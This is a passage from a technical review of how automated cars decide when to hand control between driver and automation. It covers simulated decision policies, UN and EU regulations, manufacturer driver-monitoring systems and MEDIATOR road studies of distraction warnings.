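| Driver's answer to a suggestion | Accepts, rejects or does not respond |
| Current mode and highest available mode | Manual or Level 4 |
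| Sudden automation failure | Yes or no |
| Risk if the driver drives, and if the automation drives | Low, moderate or high |

At each step, the car can do nothing, suggest or enforce a change to either mode, or make an emergency stop. A suggestion also begins to prepare the driver. Enforcing a change means carrying it out whether or not the driver has agreed.

Bakos first used simple rewards that penalised accidents and risk, and favoured low risk and reaching the end of the drive. With these rewards, the software did not learn to get the driver's approval and took many unnecessary actions, so Bakos added rewards and penalties for particular combinations of state and action.

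Suppose a driver needs ten steps to get ready while the car drives itself. The automation's risk rises from low to moderate when it has fewer than 15 steps left. If the car suggests a takeover at 14 steps and she accepts at once, she will be ready with about four steps to spare. In the simulation, she has an 80% chance of accepting a suggestion and a 10% chance of rejecting it, and otherwise she does not respond. After a sudden failure there are no steps left, and the car has to stop because she isn't ready.

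### A decision tree against a learned policy

Bakos compared two ways of choosing the actions. One was a decision tree, a set of if-then rules written by hand. It suggests a handover only when whoever is driving, the human or the automation, is becoming unfit and the other is at low risk. It carries out the handover only after the human driver agrees, and makes an emergency stop if no safe handover is possible in time.

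The other was a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error to estimate the long-term reward of each action. Bakos trained a basic version and one with two extensions and ran each policy 5,000 times.

| | Decision tree | Basic network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives ending in an accident | 1.3% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Drives completed | 17.6% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Changes to manual driving that the driver had approved | 100% | 22% | 58% |
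| Emergency stops that were justified | 100% | 81% | 57% |

The decision tree was the safest and never changed mode without approval. But if the remaining drives all ended in an emergency stop, as the set-up implies, the decision tree stopped in about 81% of drives and the extended network in about 97%. The extended network's low accident rate therefore came largely from stopping, often without good reason.

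The tree's many stops are partly due to the harshness of the simulation. Half the drives included a permanent automation failure, after which the driver had to continue alone until she became unfit. A real car that stopped this often would be useless, even if every stop were justified.

The comparison is weak evidence against learned policies in general. The decision tree also collected more reward than the networks, so the networks had not found the best policy even by the measure they were trained on. Bakos tried more than 200 training runs with different rewards, and suspects the algorithm or the training was the problem.

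The simulation also gave the tree ideal conditions. All the observations were correct at the time, including the driver's time to unfitness, which Bakos admits is hard to calculate in practice. Drivers never started a takeover themselves or changed activity while the car was driving. Accidents happened only at high risk, with a 10% probability per step, or about 65% over ten steps. Bakos expects the decision tree to fail badly if the observations contain errors and thinks a well-trained network could cope, but did not test this.

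### Planning with a limit on risk

If a single reward covers both safety and comfort, enough comfort can outweigh some danger. Vermunt (2020), in *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*, separated the two with a constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a reward for comfort and a cost for danger, and the total cost must stay within a limit. Vermunt set the cost of entering any unsafe state above that limit, so no amount of comfort could justify it. If every other action is ruled out, the car makes an emergency stop.

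The model also has to be small enough to solve during the drive. Ten factors with three values each would give 59,049 combinations. Vermunt instead reduced them to a driver score and an automation score, both from 0 to 3, and combined these with four automation levels, which gives 64 combinations. The model adds the time step and the effect of attempts to wake the driver. It plans 20 steps ahead and recalculates at the next step.

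| Automation level | Minimum driver score | Minimum automation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The table implies that a safe level exists only if the two scores add up to at least 3. If both scores are 2, the car can use level 1 or 2. If both are 1, it has to stop.

This is a neat way to deal with partial fitness, but the table assumes a driver can be less fit whenever the automation does more. If the levels correspond to SAE levels, that assumption is doubtful at Level 2, where a driver still has to notice errors without warning. A better table might require a driver score of 3 at both Level 0 and Level 2.

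Vermunt compared the planner with a simple rule that chose the highest automation level that would be safe at the next step. In the main test, the planner completed all 120 steps, while the simple rule made an emergency stop at step 47. The planner had already woken the driver by then. Under the simple rule, she was still sleepy when the automation was about to become unfit, so the car needed to wake her and lower the automation level in the same step, but it could take only one action per step.

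Simple rules did worse than a Markov model in Vermunt's experiment but better than one in Bakos's, probably because Bakos's decision tree could look ahead. Its inputs included the time left before the driver or the automation became unfit to drive, whereas Vermunt's rule looked only one step ahead. Vermunt's planner also calculated its policy from a known model, while Bakos's networks had to learn by trial and error. The results suggest that looking ahead matters more than whether a tree or a Markov model makes the decision.

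Engineers can also read and test each branch of a decision tree. Vermunt also wanted decisions to be predictable and explainable, partly because EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A planner can meet this requirement if people can understand its estimates of fitness.

### Uncertain markers

Vermunt's planner received perfect forecasts in the simulation, but the design allows for uncertainty by using the worst plausible value of each score. If both scores are estimated at 2 and each could be wrong by 1, the planner treats both as 1 and stops the car, although the most likely scores would allow two automation levels. Vermunt acknowledges that this could cause constant emergency stops unless the estimates are accurate.

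A partially observable Markov decision process treats fitness as something the car cannot observe directly. It keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it with every new marker. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the driver is unfit, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives an alarm. An unfit driver is eight times as likely as a fit one to set off the alarm (0.8 ÷ 0.1), so the odds that the driver is unfit rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. A second alarm raises the probability to 88% if the detector's errors are independent. If both alarms come from one camera in the same low sun, the errors are not independent, and the second alarm should raise the probability by less.

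The practical advantage is that the car can respond to a probability of 47% by seeking more information. For example, it could ask the driver to press a button and use her response to decide who should drive.

Bakos cites a 2020 model by van Wyk, Khojandi and Masoud that covers switching with both full and partial information. For partial information, the model uses deep reinforcement learning to find an approximate solution, because exact solutions are often too slow to compute. The model takes the driver's takeover time as given. Bakos proposes estimating it instead, which would be valuable because takeover times vary so much between drivers.

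Vermunt chose the worst-case method because a partially observable model can select an action with a small risk of disaster if it is likely to improve comfort. But Vermunt concedes that some risk is unavoidable because no estimate is certain. The two approaches could be combined by letting the car optimise comfort only among actions whose probability of danger is below a fixed limit, which somebody would still have to set.

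### When neither is fit

An emergency stop also takes time and some working automation. Vermunt's planner therefore reserves five safe steps for it and stops the car before they run out. In Bakos's tests, a stop counted as correct if the human or automation in control had fewer than three steps left and the human had not agreed to a change.

Neither reserve helps if the camera fails without warning while the driver is asleep. The car then needs backup sensors, brakes and steering that can bring it to a stop without the failed part. If the car can predict the problem, it should drive to a lay-by or a service area before the failure. It should stop in a live lane only as a last resort.

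### When a tired driver has to relieve the automation

The decision is also hard when the driver is sleepy but awake and the automation is about to become unfit. She may be fitter to drive than the automation for the next two minutes but not for the next hour, so the car has to compare how long she will stay fit with how long the automation will be unfit.

If the driver can drive safely for another ten minutes and the roadworks will take two minutes to pass, a takeover is reasonable as long as the automation resumes afterwards. If an hour of heavy rain lies ahead, the car should take her to a service area while it still can, because giving her control would only postpone the stop until she was in a worse state.

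Bakos's model cannot represent this properly. Each time the driver takes over, the simulation gives her a new random time to unfitness of 30 to 50 steps, as if every period of automation had rested her. Ugurlu's poster on another TU Delft student project includes sleepiness in the state by dividing the Karolinska scale into four bands: alert (1 to 4), neither alert nor sleepy (5), signs of sleepiness (6 and 7) and sleepy (8 and 9). A model with these bands could treat a takeover at 7 differently from one at 4. It would also need to track how sleepiness develops, because a person at 7 who has been awake all night will not recover by watching the road for a while.

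### When control swings back and forth

If the automation's fitness hovers around a threshold, a simple rule could switch control every few seconds. Each takeover would interrupt the driver, and she could lose track of who was driving.

Vermunt discouraged this by deducting points for each change of level. The version of the reward that favours automation gives 10 points per step for each extra level and deducts 10 for each change. Going up one level and back down therefore loses 20 points, which the car recovers in two steps if later rewards count fully. Vermunt expected each step to last a couple of seconds, so going up a level for only six seconds could earn more points than it loses. With two-second steps, the penalty would have to be about 150 points per change to rule out optional changes lasting less than a minute. Another version deducts 100 points per change and gives no points for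 automation, so the planner changes level only when safety requires it.

Engineers can get a similar effect with two thresholds. To use invented numbers, the automation might have to give up control when its score falls below 3.5 but not be offered again until the score has stayed above 4.2 for a minute. The delay should apply only to optional handovers, because a takeover needed for safety cannot wait a minute.

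### Consent and enforcement

When the driver refuses a change of control, the right response depends on who would be taking over. If the automation is becoming unfit and the driver refuses to take over or does not answer, the car should not force control on her, because switching off the automation does not make her ready to drive. It should continue for as long as it safely can and then stop.

The decision is harder when the car detects that the driver is unfit but she refuses to let the automation drive. The case for giving the automation control without her consent is strongest when she cannot answer, for example because she has fainted. Even a conscious driver may be wrong to refuse, since tiredness and alcohol affect her judgement. Bakos points out that a driver at Level 4 cannot be expected to respond quickly, so the car may also have to stop without her approval after a sudden failure.

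The main argument for requiring consent is that detectors make errors. Bakos gives the example of a car that fails to recognise that its driver is fit and refuses to return control to her. If the car has also misread the road, she may see the danger but be unable to prevent it. Such errors could be common. In the earlier example of a commercial fatigue detector, a car that acted on every alarm would take control from a fit driver about three times as often as from an unfit one.

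As a compromise, Bakos allowed emergency stops without approval but designed the system to seek approval before changing modes. CORDIS describes a similar division in MEDIATOR, whose decision logic recommends changes of automation level, triggers corrective actions and enforces only emergency actions. SWOV's summary of MEDIATOR's requirements also lists human autonomy among the ethical considerations.

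This division is sensible because it requires the strongest evidence for the action that leaves the driver the least choice. One drowsiness alarm may justify suggesting automation, and several may justify repeating the suggestion more firmly. The automation should take control only on nearly conclusive evidence, such as closed eyes and no response to a loud alarm. Even then, the driver should normally be able to regain control by deliberately moving the wheel or brake, because the detector may be wrong. A drunk driver could abuse this override, and no rule based on consent can prevent that.

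### Sharing control instead of switching it

Shared control avoids an abrupt switch by letting the driver and the automation steer or brake together, with a balance that can change gradually. Van Nes and colleagues see it as promising for the green zone, where both are fit to drive. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) uses it when the automation has partly failed, so that the driver can correct the automation's mistakes. The paper notes that most research on shared control assumes the automation is more reliable than the driver and should correct the driver's mistakes.

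The software predicts where the car will be in half a second. It calculates a sideways risk from the distance to the edge of the safe area, and a forward and backward risk from the distances and speeds of other vehicles. Graded if-then rules convert the two risks into α, the automation's maximum authority, which is close to 1 when both risks are low and falls as either rises. If the automation's command is far too large or in the wrong direction, the software replaces it with α times the command it should have given, and the driver supplies the rest.

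For example, the automation calculates that the wheels should turn by 4 degrees, but a fault adds 17 degrees. If α has fallen to 0.3, the automation contributes only 1.2 degrees (0.3 × 4) and the driver has to contribute the other 2.8. The fault no longer pushes the car out of its lane, and the driver has more influence than the automation over where it goes.

Huang and colleagues tested the system in two computer simulations. In one, a steering fault grew to about 17 degrees within a second while the car was keeping its lane. In the other, a fault added 3 m/s² of acceleration on a tight bend. The car stayed on course both times, and the driver kept final authority.

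The driver was also simulated, and the model was idealised. Huang and colleagues based it on five people who each made 20 lane changes in a simulator, and gave it a response lag of 0.2 seconds, which is plausible for somebody who is already steering. A driver doing a visual task takes about two seconds on average to respond to an urgent takeover request, and by then the car in the steering test could have left its lane. This kind of shared control therefore needs a driver who is watching the road with their hands on the wheel, so a driver at Level 3 could not read while using it.

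The method also depends on knowing what the automation should have done. This works for a faulty steering motor, because the software can compare the motor's action with the original command. But if the camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, the original command and the safe area used to calculate the risk are both wrong. The software could then leave the automation with nearly full authority while it steered the car out of its lane.

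Sharing control would be most attractive in the middle of the Fitness Plane, where the driver and the automation are both partly degraded and neither is a good choice to drive alone. Huang and colleagues' system does not cover this case, because it reduces only the automation's authority and relies on the driver to make up the difference. A drowsy driver may also find a gradual transfer harder to notice than a takeover request. The car would have to show her how much of the steering it was leaving to her and check that she was doing it.

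## Which markers do current rules and cars on sale act on?

The main regulations for partly automated cars set separate conditions for the driver and the automation, and a car that detects a breach has to warn the driver, issue a takeover request or stop. They do not require the car to work out whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive.

The most detailed rules come from the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical requirements. In countries that apply a UN regulation, an authority has to approve each type of car before it goes on sale. The central text for Level 3 is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, it came into force in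 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the limit has been 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### What triggers a takeover request at Level 3

Regulation 157 lists triggers on both sides.

| What the car detects | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| An event known in advance, such as the motorway exit | Issue a takeover request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds |
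| Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a fallen load or an approaching emergency vehicle | Issue a request on detection |
| A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Issue a request immediately |
| The driver is out of the seat for more than a second, or her belt is unbuckled | Issue a request |
| The driver seems unavailable | Warn her immediately, and issue a request if the warning has lasted 15 seconds |
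| The driver presses the brake or accelerator, or operates the indicator, beyond a set threshold | Issue a request |

The first two rows list mostly factors. The last row uses the driver's own actions, which may mean she has seen a problem or just wants to drive.

For an event known in advance, the regulation implies a minimum time budget. The car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver and should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it holds 130 km/h while waiting, it covers 361 metres, then another 163 metres while braking to a stop, so the request has to come at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the exit. That is longer than the budgets of 5 to 15 seconds that Liang and colleagues found in the research literature.

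An unexpected obstacle leaves much less time. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. A driver who is reading would need about half that time just to make her first input. The regulation therefore requires the automation to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to keep driving after it has issued the request.

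The regulation is less specific about errors that the automation has not noticed. The car must check itself continuously, for example by confirming after each start that it has detected at least one object at its declared range. It must also compensate for weather that shortens this range, by slowing down or handing over control. But no provision requires the car to estimate while driving whether the automation has misread the scene. Instead, the manufacturer must show at approval that a single perception error in a fault-free system should not create a hazard.

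### How the car judges that the driver is available

Regulation 157 counts a driver as available only if at least two criteria have each shown this within the last 30 seconds. Its examples are blinking, eye closure, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and the use of a control that only the driver operates. The manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify them with evidence.

These criteria suit a level of automation at which the driver may read instead of watching the road. A reader who blinks and turns her head will pass. A drunk driver will also pass, as will someone with a laptop on her knees, although the laptop user may need longer to take over. The criteria separate drivers who can respond from those who can't, but they don't estimate how long a response will take.

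They can also be slow. The table shows what happens when a driver falls asleep just after her last sign of availability. Her car uses the longest intervals allowed before the request and starts braking as early as the rules normally permit.

| Event | Time since last sign of availability |
|---|---|
| The car classes her as unavailable and warns her | 30 s |
| Takeover request | 45 s |
| The request becomes more intense and includes vibration | 49 s |
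| The minimal risk manoeuvre starts | 55 s |
| The car comes to a stop from 130 km/h | 64 s |

The car would travel more than 2 km in this time. A manufacturer can make this time much shorter, since the regulation allows the system to class the driver as unavailable at any moment, and a camera can detect closed eyes within seconds.

### From the request to the stop

When a takeover request starts, the car has to switch off any film or game on its own screens. The driver can end the automation with a dedicated control, or by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a request, she can also end it by taking hold of the wheel, provided that the car confirms she is attentive. To confirm this, the car has to detect that she is looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or making head movements directed mainly towards driving.

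The attention check uses gaze sensibly because it comes when the car is about to release control, but it cannot detect sleep inertia. A driver just woken by the alarm can grip the wheel and look ahead within 10 seconds, and the car may then return control to her while she is still groggy.

She also gets little help once she has control. The car is not allowed to switch automatically to continuous lane keeping or speed control. It may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on. The ban makes it harder for her to mistake a lower level of automation for a higher one. It also rules out an automatic step down from Level 3 to Level 2, which several decision models in the previous section would allow.

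If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure. That paragraph of the rules sets no latest start time. The car must turn on its hazard lights and stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver cannot use the automation again until she has restarted the car.

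Every car approved under the regulation must record these events and the reason for each takeover request, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. Unlike California's disengagement reports, these records would show which markers end automation in everyday use. They would be less useful for measuring takeover times, because the timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse for responses that often take two or three seconds.

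### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two parallel texts are a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can adapt to their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve cars before sale. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object.

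The new texts cover far more roads and vehicles than Regulation 157 but contain fewer numbers. According to a World Forum session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its reports from cars in use and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) than on tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer could therefore use a better marker than blinking without waiting for an amendment, but two manufacturers could also satisfy the same rule with very different markers.

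*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that need a "fallback user", who has to take control on request, from features that do not. A car with a feature that needs a fallback user has to verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, and has to bring itself to a safe state if the user does not respond.

Governments are still debating what "ready" means. The regulation's term is "suitably engaged", and part of the test is whether the person has looked at an area relevant to driving. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), divides that area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments. Depending on the feature and the situation, the person might have to look at one or several of these zones. This is close to the later version of AttenD, which has several buffers.

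In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed further changes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls, a criterion that would replace contact with the steering wheel, and would also have to respond appropriately to the transfer. The automation would give up control gradually and could take it back if nobody was controlling the car safely. How the driver drives would then be a marker in its own right, which makes sense because steering and braking become informative again as soon as she starts to drive. The text that governments are considering for January does not include these proposals.

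### Hands and eyes at Level 2

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It contains no takeover request in the Level 3 sense, because the driver always remains responsible. Instead, the car has to check that the driver is still supervising by monitoring whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both.

ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, summarises the original requirements in *New UN regulation paves the way*. The driver must keep their hands on the wheel, and an alarm must sound after 5 seconds of visual disengagement. Both markers lead to a distinct warning, and if the driver ignores it and takes no control action, the car must bring itself to a complete stop.

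The regulation describes two problems familiar from the research. According to its introduction, drivers tend to supervise a system less closely the better it works. The regulation also states that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. A driver who holds the wheel and stares ahead while thinking about something else meets the criteria for both hands and gaze.

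The rules are starting to rely less on whether drivers hold the wheel and more on where they look. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed in April 2026, that covers periods in which the car withholds its request to hold the wheel and adds stronger monitoring of disengagement. If drivers may let go, gaze becomes the main evidence that they are supervising. Missed glances then matter more, as do the late reactions to hazards that Lee and colleagues found in hands-off driving.

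### Drowsiness and distraction warnings in the EU

Two EU rules apply whether or not a car has automation. The first, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), covers drowsiness warnings. Optalert, which sells drowsiness detectors, says in *Direct Mapping to the KSS* that a system may warn the driver at level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and must do so at level 8 or above. For approval tests, manufacturers may replace participants' self-ratings with another measure if they have evidence that it is valid.

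A memorandum from the European Commission describes the marker as a driving or steering pattern typical of a tired driver. A system that meets the requirement by analysing steering may detect nothing in a partly automated car at Level 2. Manufacturers may use an eyelid camera instead, but the system has to work without facial recognition or other biometric information, so it can't depend on recognising the driver to load her personal baseline.

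Drivers can switch off the warnings but not the system itself, and a weak point of the rule is that frequent false alarms would give them a reason to do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the suppliers' association CLEPA argued in a UN working group on these systems against adding a requirement for specificity or for the share of alarms that are correct. The proposal implies that the current test has no such requirement. If so, a detector could pass by catching enough drowsy drivers, however often it also warned alert ones.

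The second rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, covers distraction and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2026. *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, by the supplier Seeing Machines, gives the rule's limits. If the driver looks continuously at a defined area away from the road, the car has to warn her within 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more, and within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. The warning has to be visual, with a sound or a vibration, and may intensify until she looks back.

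Because the limits are fixed, the distance a driver can travel before the car has to warn her drops abruptly from 82 metres at 49 km/h to 49 metres at 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, the 3.5-second limit allows 126 metres. The rule also covers only single continuous glances, so it would not require a warning for a driver who empties her AttenD buffer with a series of short looks. The 3.5-second limit is stricter than the 5 seconds in the Level 2 regulation, although Ahlström and colleagues argue that Level 2 may need the strictest monitoring of all.

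In March 2026, the World Forum adopted a UN regulation based on the EU distraction rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so other countries may adopt the same limits.

### Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers want good scores, and the ratings cover markers that the law leaves out. The 2023 protocol already included repeated short glances away from the road, with a limit of 10 seconds in total within any 30 seconds, which catches much of the distraction that a limit on single glances misses.

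Euro NCAP's draft driver engagement protocol for 2026 distinguishes impairment that builds up during a drive, typically sleepiness, from impairment present at the start, such as the effect of drugs. It also distinguishes between microsleep, sleep and unresponsiveness, which is probably caused by sudden illness or extreme fatigue. The car can respond to impairment with a warning, an intervention or both.

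These distinctions are useful because a warning may be enough after a microsleep, but a driver who has fainted needs the car to stop. Euro NCAP's 6-second limit for closed or averted eyes is much shorter than the 30 seconds that Regulation 157 allows. A Level 3 car could apply the 6-second limit to closed eyes but not to averted eyes, because a driver who is reading looks away for much longer.

### The United States and China

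The United States has no comparable federal rule. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates defects once the cars are on the road. NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but the UN text binds the United States only if the country adopts it in domestic law. In July 2026 the agency opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance.

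NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems or higher automation. In its comments on the UN draft, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) asked for these reports to state whether the system was outside its operational design domain, whether it had requested a takeover and whether it had begun a minimal risk manoeuvre. It also asked for the number of miles driven with automation on. Without these details, investigators cannot tell from a report whether a marker failed to appear or appeared but did not help.

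China took part in drafting the UN texts. At a January 2026 meeting, its representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

### What three systems act on

Manufacturers have combined the permitted markers in different ways. The table summarises how Mercedes-Benz, General Motors and Tesla have described three of their systems. For Drive Pilot, it covers the version Mercedes-Benz launched in Germany in 2022, with approval under Regulation 157.

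| System | Driver markers | Automation markers and factors | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot (Level 3) | Prolonged eye closure, leaving the seat, unfastening the belt | Wet road, emergency vehicle, roadworks, tunnel | Stops with hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks the doors |
| Super Cruise (hands-free Level 2) | Head or eyes turned away from the road | Lane markings not detected, end of the mapped road | Slows to a stop and contacts an operator |
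| Autopilot (Level 2) | No turning force on the wheel; since 2021, also gaze | Lane markings not detected, poor visibility | Slows to a stop with hazard lights on |

The entries for the automation are mostly factors, many of which a car can detect without measuring its own performance. For example, Drive Pilot used a moisture sensor in the wheel arch and microphones for detecting sirens. MEDIATOR's road prototype took a similar approach.

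### When a hand on the wheel is not attention

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane near Mountain View, California, accelerated to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. At the time, Autopilot monitored a driver's engagement through the turning force (torque) on the steering wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car had detected the driver's hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not during the last 6. The Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

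For more than half of that minute, the marker indicated an engaged driver. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, in Florida in 2016, the Board had called torque a poor surrogate for engagement because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Torque sensing can also produce false alarms for careful drivers, since a hand resting lightly on the wheel may apply too little force to register.

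Even if a detector had registered the missing hands immediately, the driver, who was absorbed in a game, would have had only 6 seconds to look up, understand that the car was leaving its lane and steer back. A gaze camera might have warned him earlier in that minute.

NHTSA later investigated Autopilot crashes more widely, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. A software update added more prominent alerts, extra checks when the driver switches on automatic steering, and suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to supervise it. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Autopilot's weak system for keeping drivers engaged did not suit automation that could operate so permissively. The same torque sensor would therefore do less harm in a car whose automation worked only on roads it could handle. NHTSA also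 opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because updated cars had crashed.

### Does any rule compare the driver with the automation?

Regulation 157 allows the automation to be switched on only when the driver is available and the road, the weather and the system's self-check are all satisfactory. Of van Nes and colleagues' four combinations of driver and automation fitness, it therefore allows automation to start only in the one where both are fit.

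Under Regulation 157, the automation may start only after a deliberate action by a driver who counts as available. It therefore cannot take over from a driver who is nodding off at the wheel, which is the case in which it might help most. If the driver falls asleep after the automation has started, the car has to prompt her to take over, although it has just classed her as unable to. If she doesn't respond, it has to stop, although its automation may be working perfectly. The rule is consistent with Level 3, but it means the car can act on the driver's unfitness only by waking her or stopping.

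The regulation also provides for brief shifts in authority between the driver and the automation. The force needed to override the steering must vary with whether the driver is attentive, and the car may weaken or ignore her input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The second provision lets the automation act against her judgement, but only for one manoeuvre.

Above all, the rules do not require cars to predict how long a driver will need to take over or how long she will stay fit to do so. Level 3 cars must allow at least 10 seconds whether she is watching the traffic or has a laptop on her knees. ISO's standard on driver readiness at Level 2, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), offers common terms and a framework for comparing methods but sets no technical requirements. Heart rate, pupil size and sleep stage are not among the criteria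 in Regulation 157, which is reasonable because some of these work poorly outside the laboratory. The regulation also omits what the driver is holding, which is harder to justify because cameras recognise phones well and a handheld device is among the better-supported reasons to allow more time.

One of the October 2026 proposals for Regulation 185 would require a car to go straight to a safe stop if too little time remained to hand over control. To apply that rule, the car would need an estimate of how long its automation could continue and how long the driver would need to take over. This would bring the law closer to MEDIATOR's comparison of those two times.

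## Do handovers and warnings triggered by markers help when tested with drivers?

A car can accurately detect that a driver is distracted and warn her as the rules require without making her safer, because her safety also depends on how she responds. To measure the effect, researchers have to test a complete system with drivers and compare it with an alternative. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes three such tests that MEDIATOR ran on public roads. The results of two of them seem to conflict on whether distraction warnings work.

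### Two road studies of distraction

In one study, distraction warnings had no significant effect on how distracted professional drivers were while using a Volvo with real Level 2 automation. In the other, 50 members of the public sat in a car that only appeared to drive itself, and they were distracted for less of the time with MEDIATOR's full interface than with a simpler one.

The professional drivers were almost certainly the ones from the 70-hour automation trial described earlier. Ahlström and colleagues write that there were ten, but they cite Fiorentino and colleagues, who describe seven drivers making ten one-hour drives each. The drivers' ages and sexes also match De Campos and colleagues' account of the trial, so Ahlström and colleagues probably gave the number of drives per driver by mistake.

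The seven drivers used the MEDIATOR system without distraction warnings for their first four drives and with them for their last four. Distraction hardly differed between the two sets of drives (p = 0.58), but with so few drivers, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because the drives without warnings always came first, they also could not separate the effect of the warnings from that of growing familiarity with the car.

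The 50-person study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a human plays the part of the machine. A professional drove a right-hand-drive Jeep while the participant sat on the left, behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals, and acted as if the car were driving itself. Each participant made two trips of about 82 km on different days, one with each interface. The simple interface had icons and sounds. The full one added distraction warnings, spoken messages, coloured lights, a countdown to the next change of automation level and offers of more automation.

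The distraction results come from about the first seven minutes, on the edge of the Swedish city of Linköping. Participants had to supervise the car as they would at Level 2, and could do a search task on a touchscreen when they thought it reasonable. Usable data came from 27 people. Participants counted as distracted when their AttenD buffer was empty.

| Median across participants | Simple interface | Full interface |
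|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted | 1.12% | 0.67% |
| Longest single distraction | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |

Over seven minutes, those shares amount to about 4.7 and 2.8 seconds, so the gain was roughly two seconds. The 0.8-second reduction in the maximum may matter more. Fiorentino and colleagues cite research in which a driver's longest glance away from the road predicted crash risk more consistently than total time looking away. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 11 metres in 0.8 seconds.

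### Why the results differ

In the Volvo, the researchers switched the warnings on and left most of the system unchanged, but in the Jeep they compared a whole package of features with an interface that lacked most of them. Participants may have looked at the road more because of the warnings, the countdown showing when their duties would change, or both. Fiorentino and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects.

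The warnings may not have caused most of the benefit. The software that decided when to warn ran only once a second, which delayed some warnings by several seconds. With the simple interface, half the participants never had a distraction longer than 1.8 seconds, so a late warning would often have reached someone who was already looking at the road again. The warnings could still have helped by making people careful to avoid the next one.

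The warnings also differed. The Volvo gave the same warning every time, while the Jeep started with a message, a sound and a gentle vibration of the seat belt, then escalated if the distraction continued. Ahlström and colleagues suggest that drivers may comply better with a warning that reflects how serious the distraction is, which would require a detector that measures severity. They also point out that the professionals may have looked at the display more because they were expected to give feedback on it.

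The studies may agree on one measure, the number of distractions. According to Ahlström and colleagues, the Volvo study tested whether warnings reduced that number. The number did not fall significantly in the Jeep either, although participants there were distracted for less time in total.

The Volvo drivers also looked away from the road slightly more with the MEDIATOR system available than without it (p = 0.04). Ahlström and colleagues attribute this to the extra display and its constantly changing time budget. But the drivers looked at the display an average of 213 times in the drive without a time budget, not much less than the 232 times in the first four drives. Habit may partly explain why they still looked so often. On the motorway they looked at it less on the way back, perhaps because they had learned that it had nothing to show. By the last four drives, the average had fallen to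 154. Both reports consider the extra time looking away too small to add much risk.

### Offering automation to a tired or distracted driver

MEDIATOR's road test of offering automation to drowsy drivers used participants who were wide awake. In the Italian study, 16 participants rode in the same Jeep on a 46 km route near Turin and imagined becoming drowsy, after which the car offered to drive. The researchers chose rested participants so that they could repeat the situation reliably.

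The participants rated every part of the interface positively and wanted the alerts to escalate faster. The display showed an eye and the Italian word for "degraded", and some participants could not tell whether it referred to them or to the car. This ambiguity is serious in a system that compares the driver with the car. The test gives no evidence that a drowsy driver would accept the offer or be safer afterwards.

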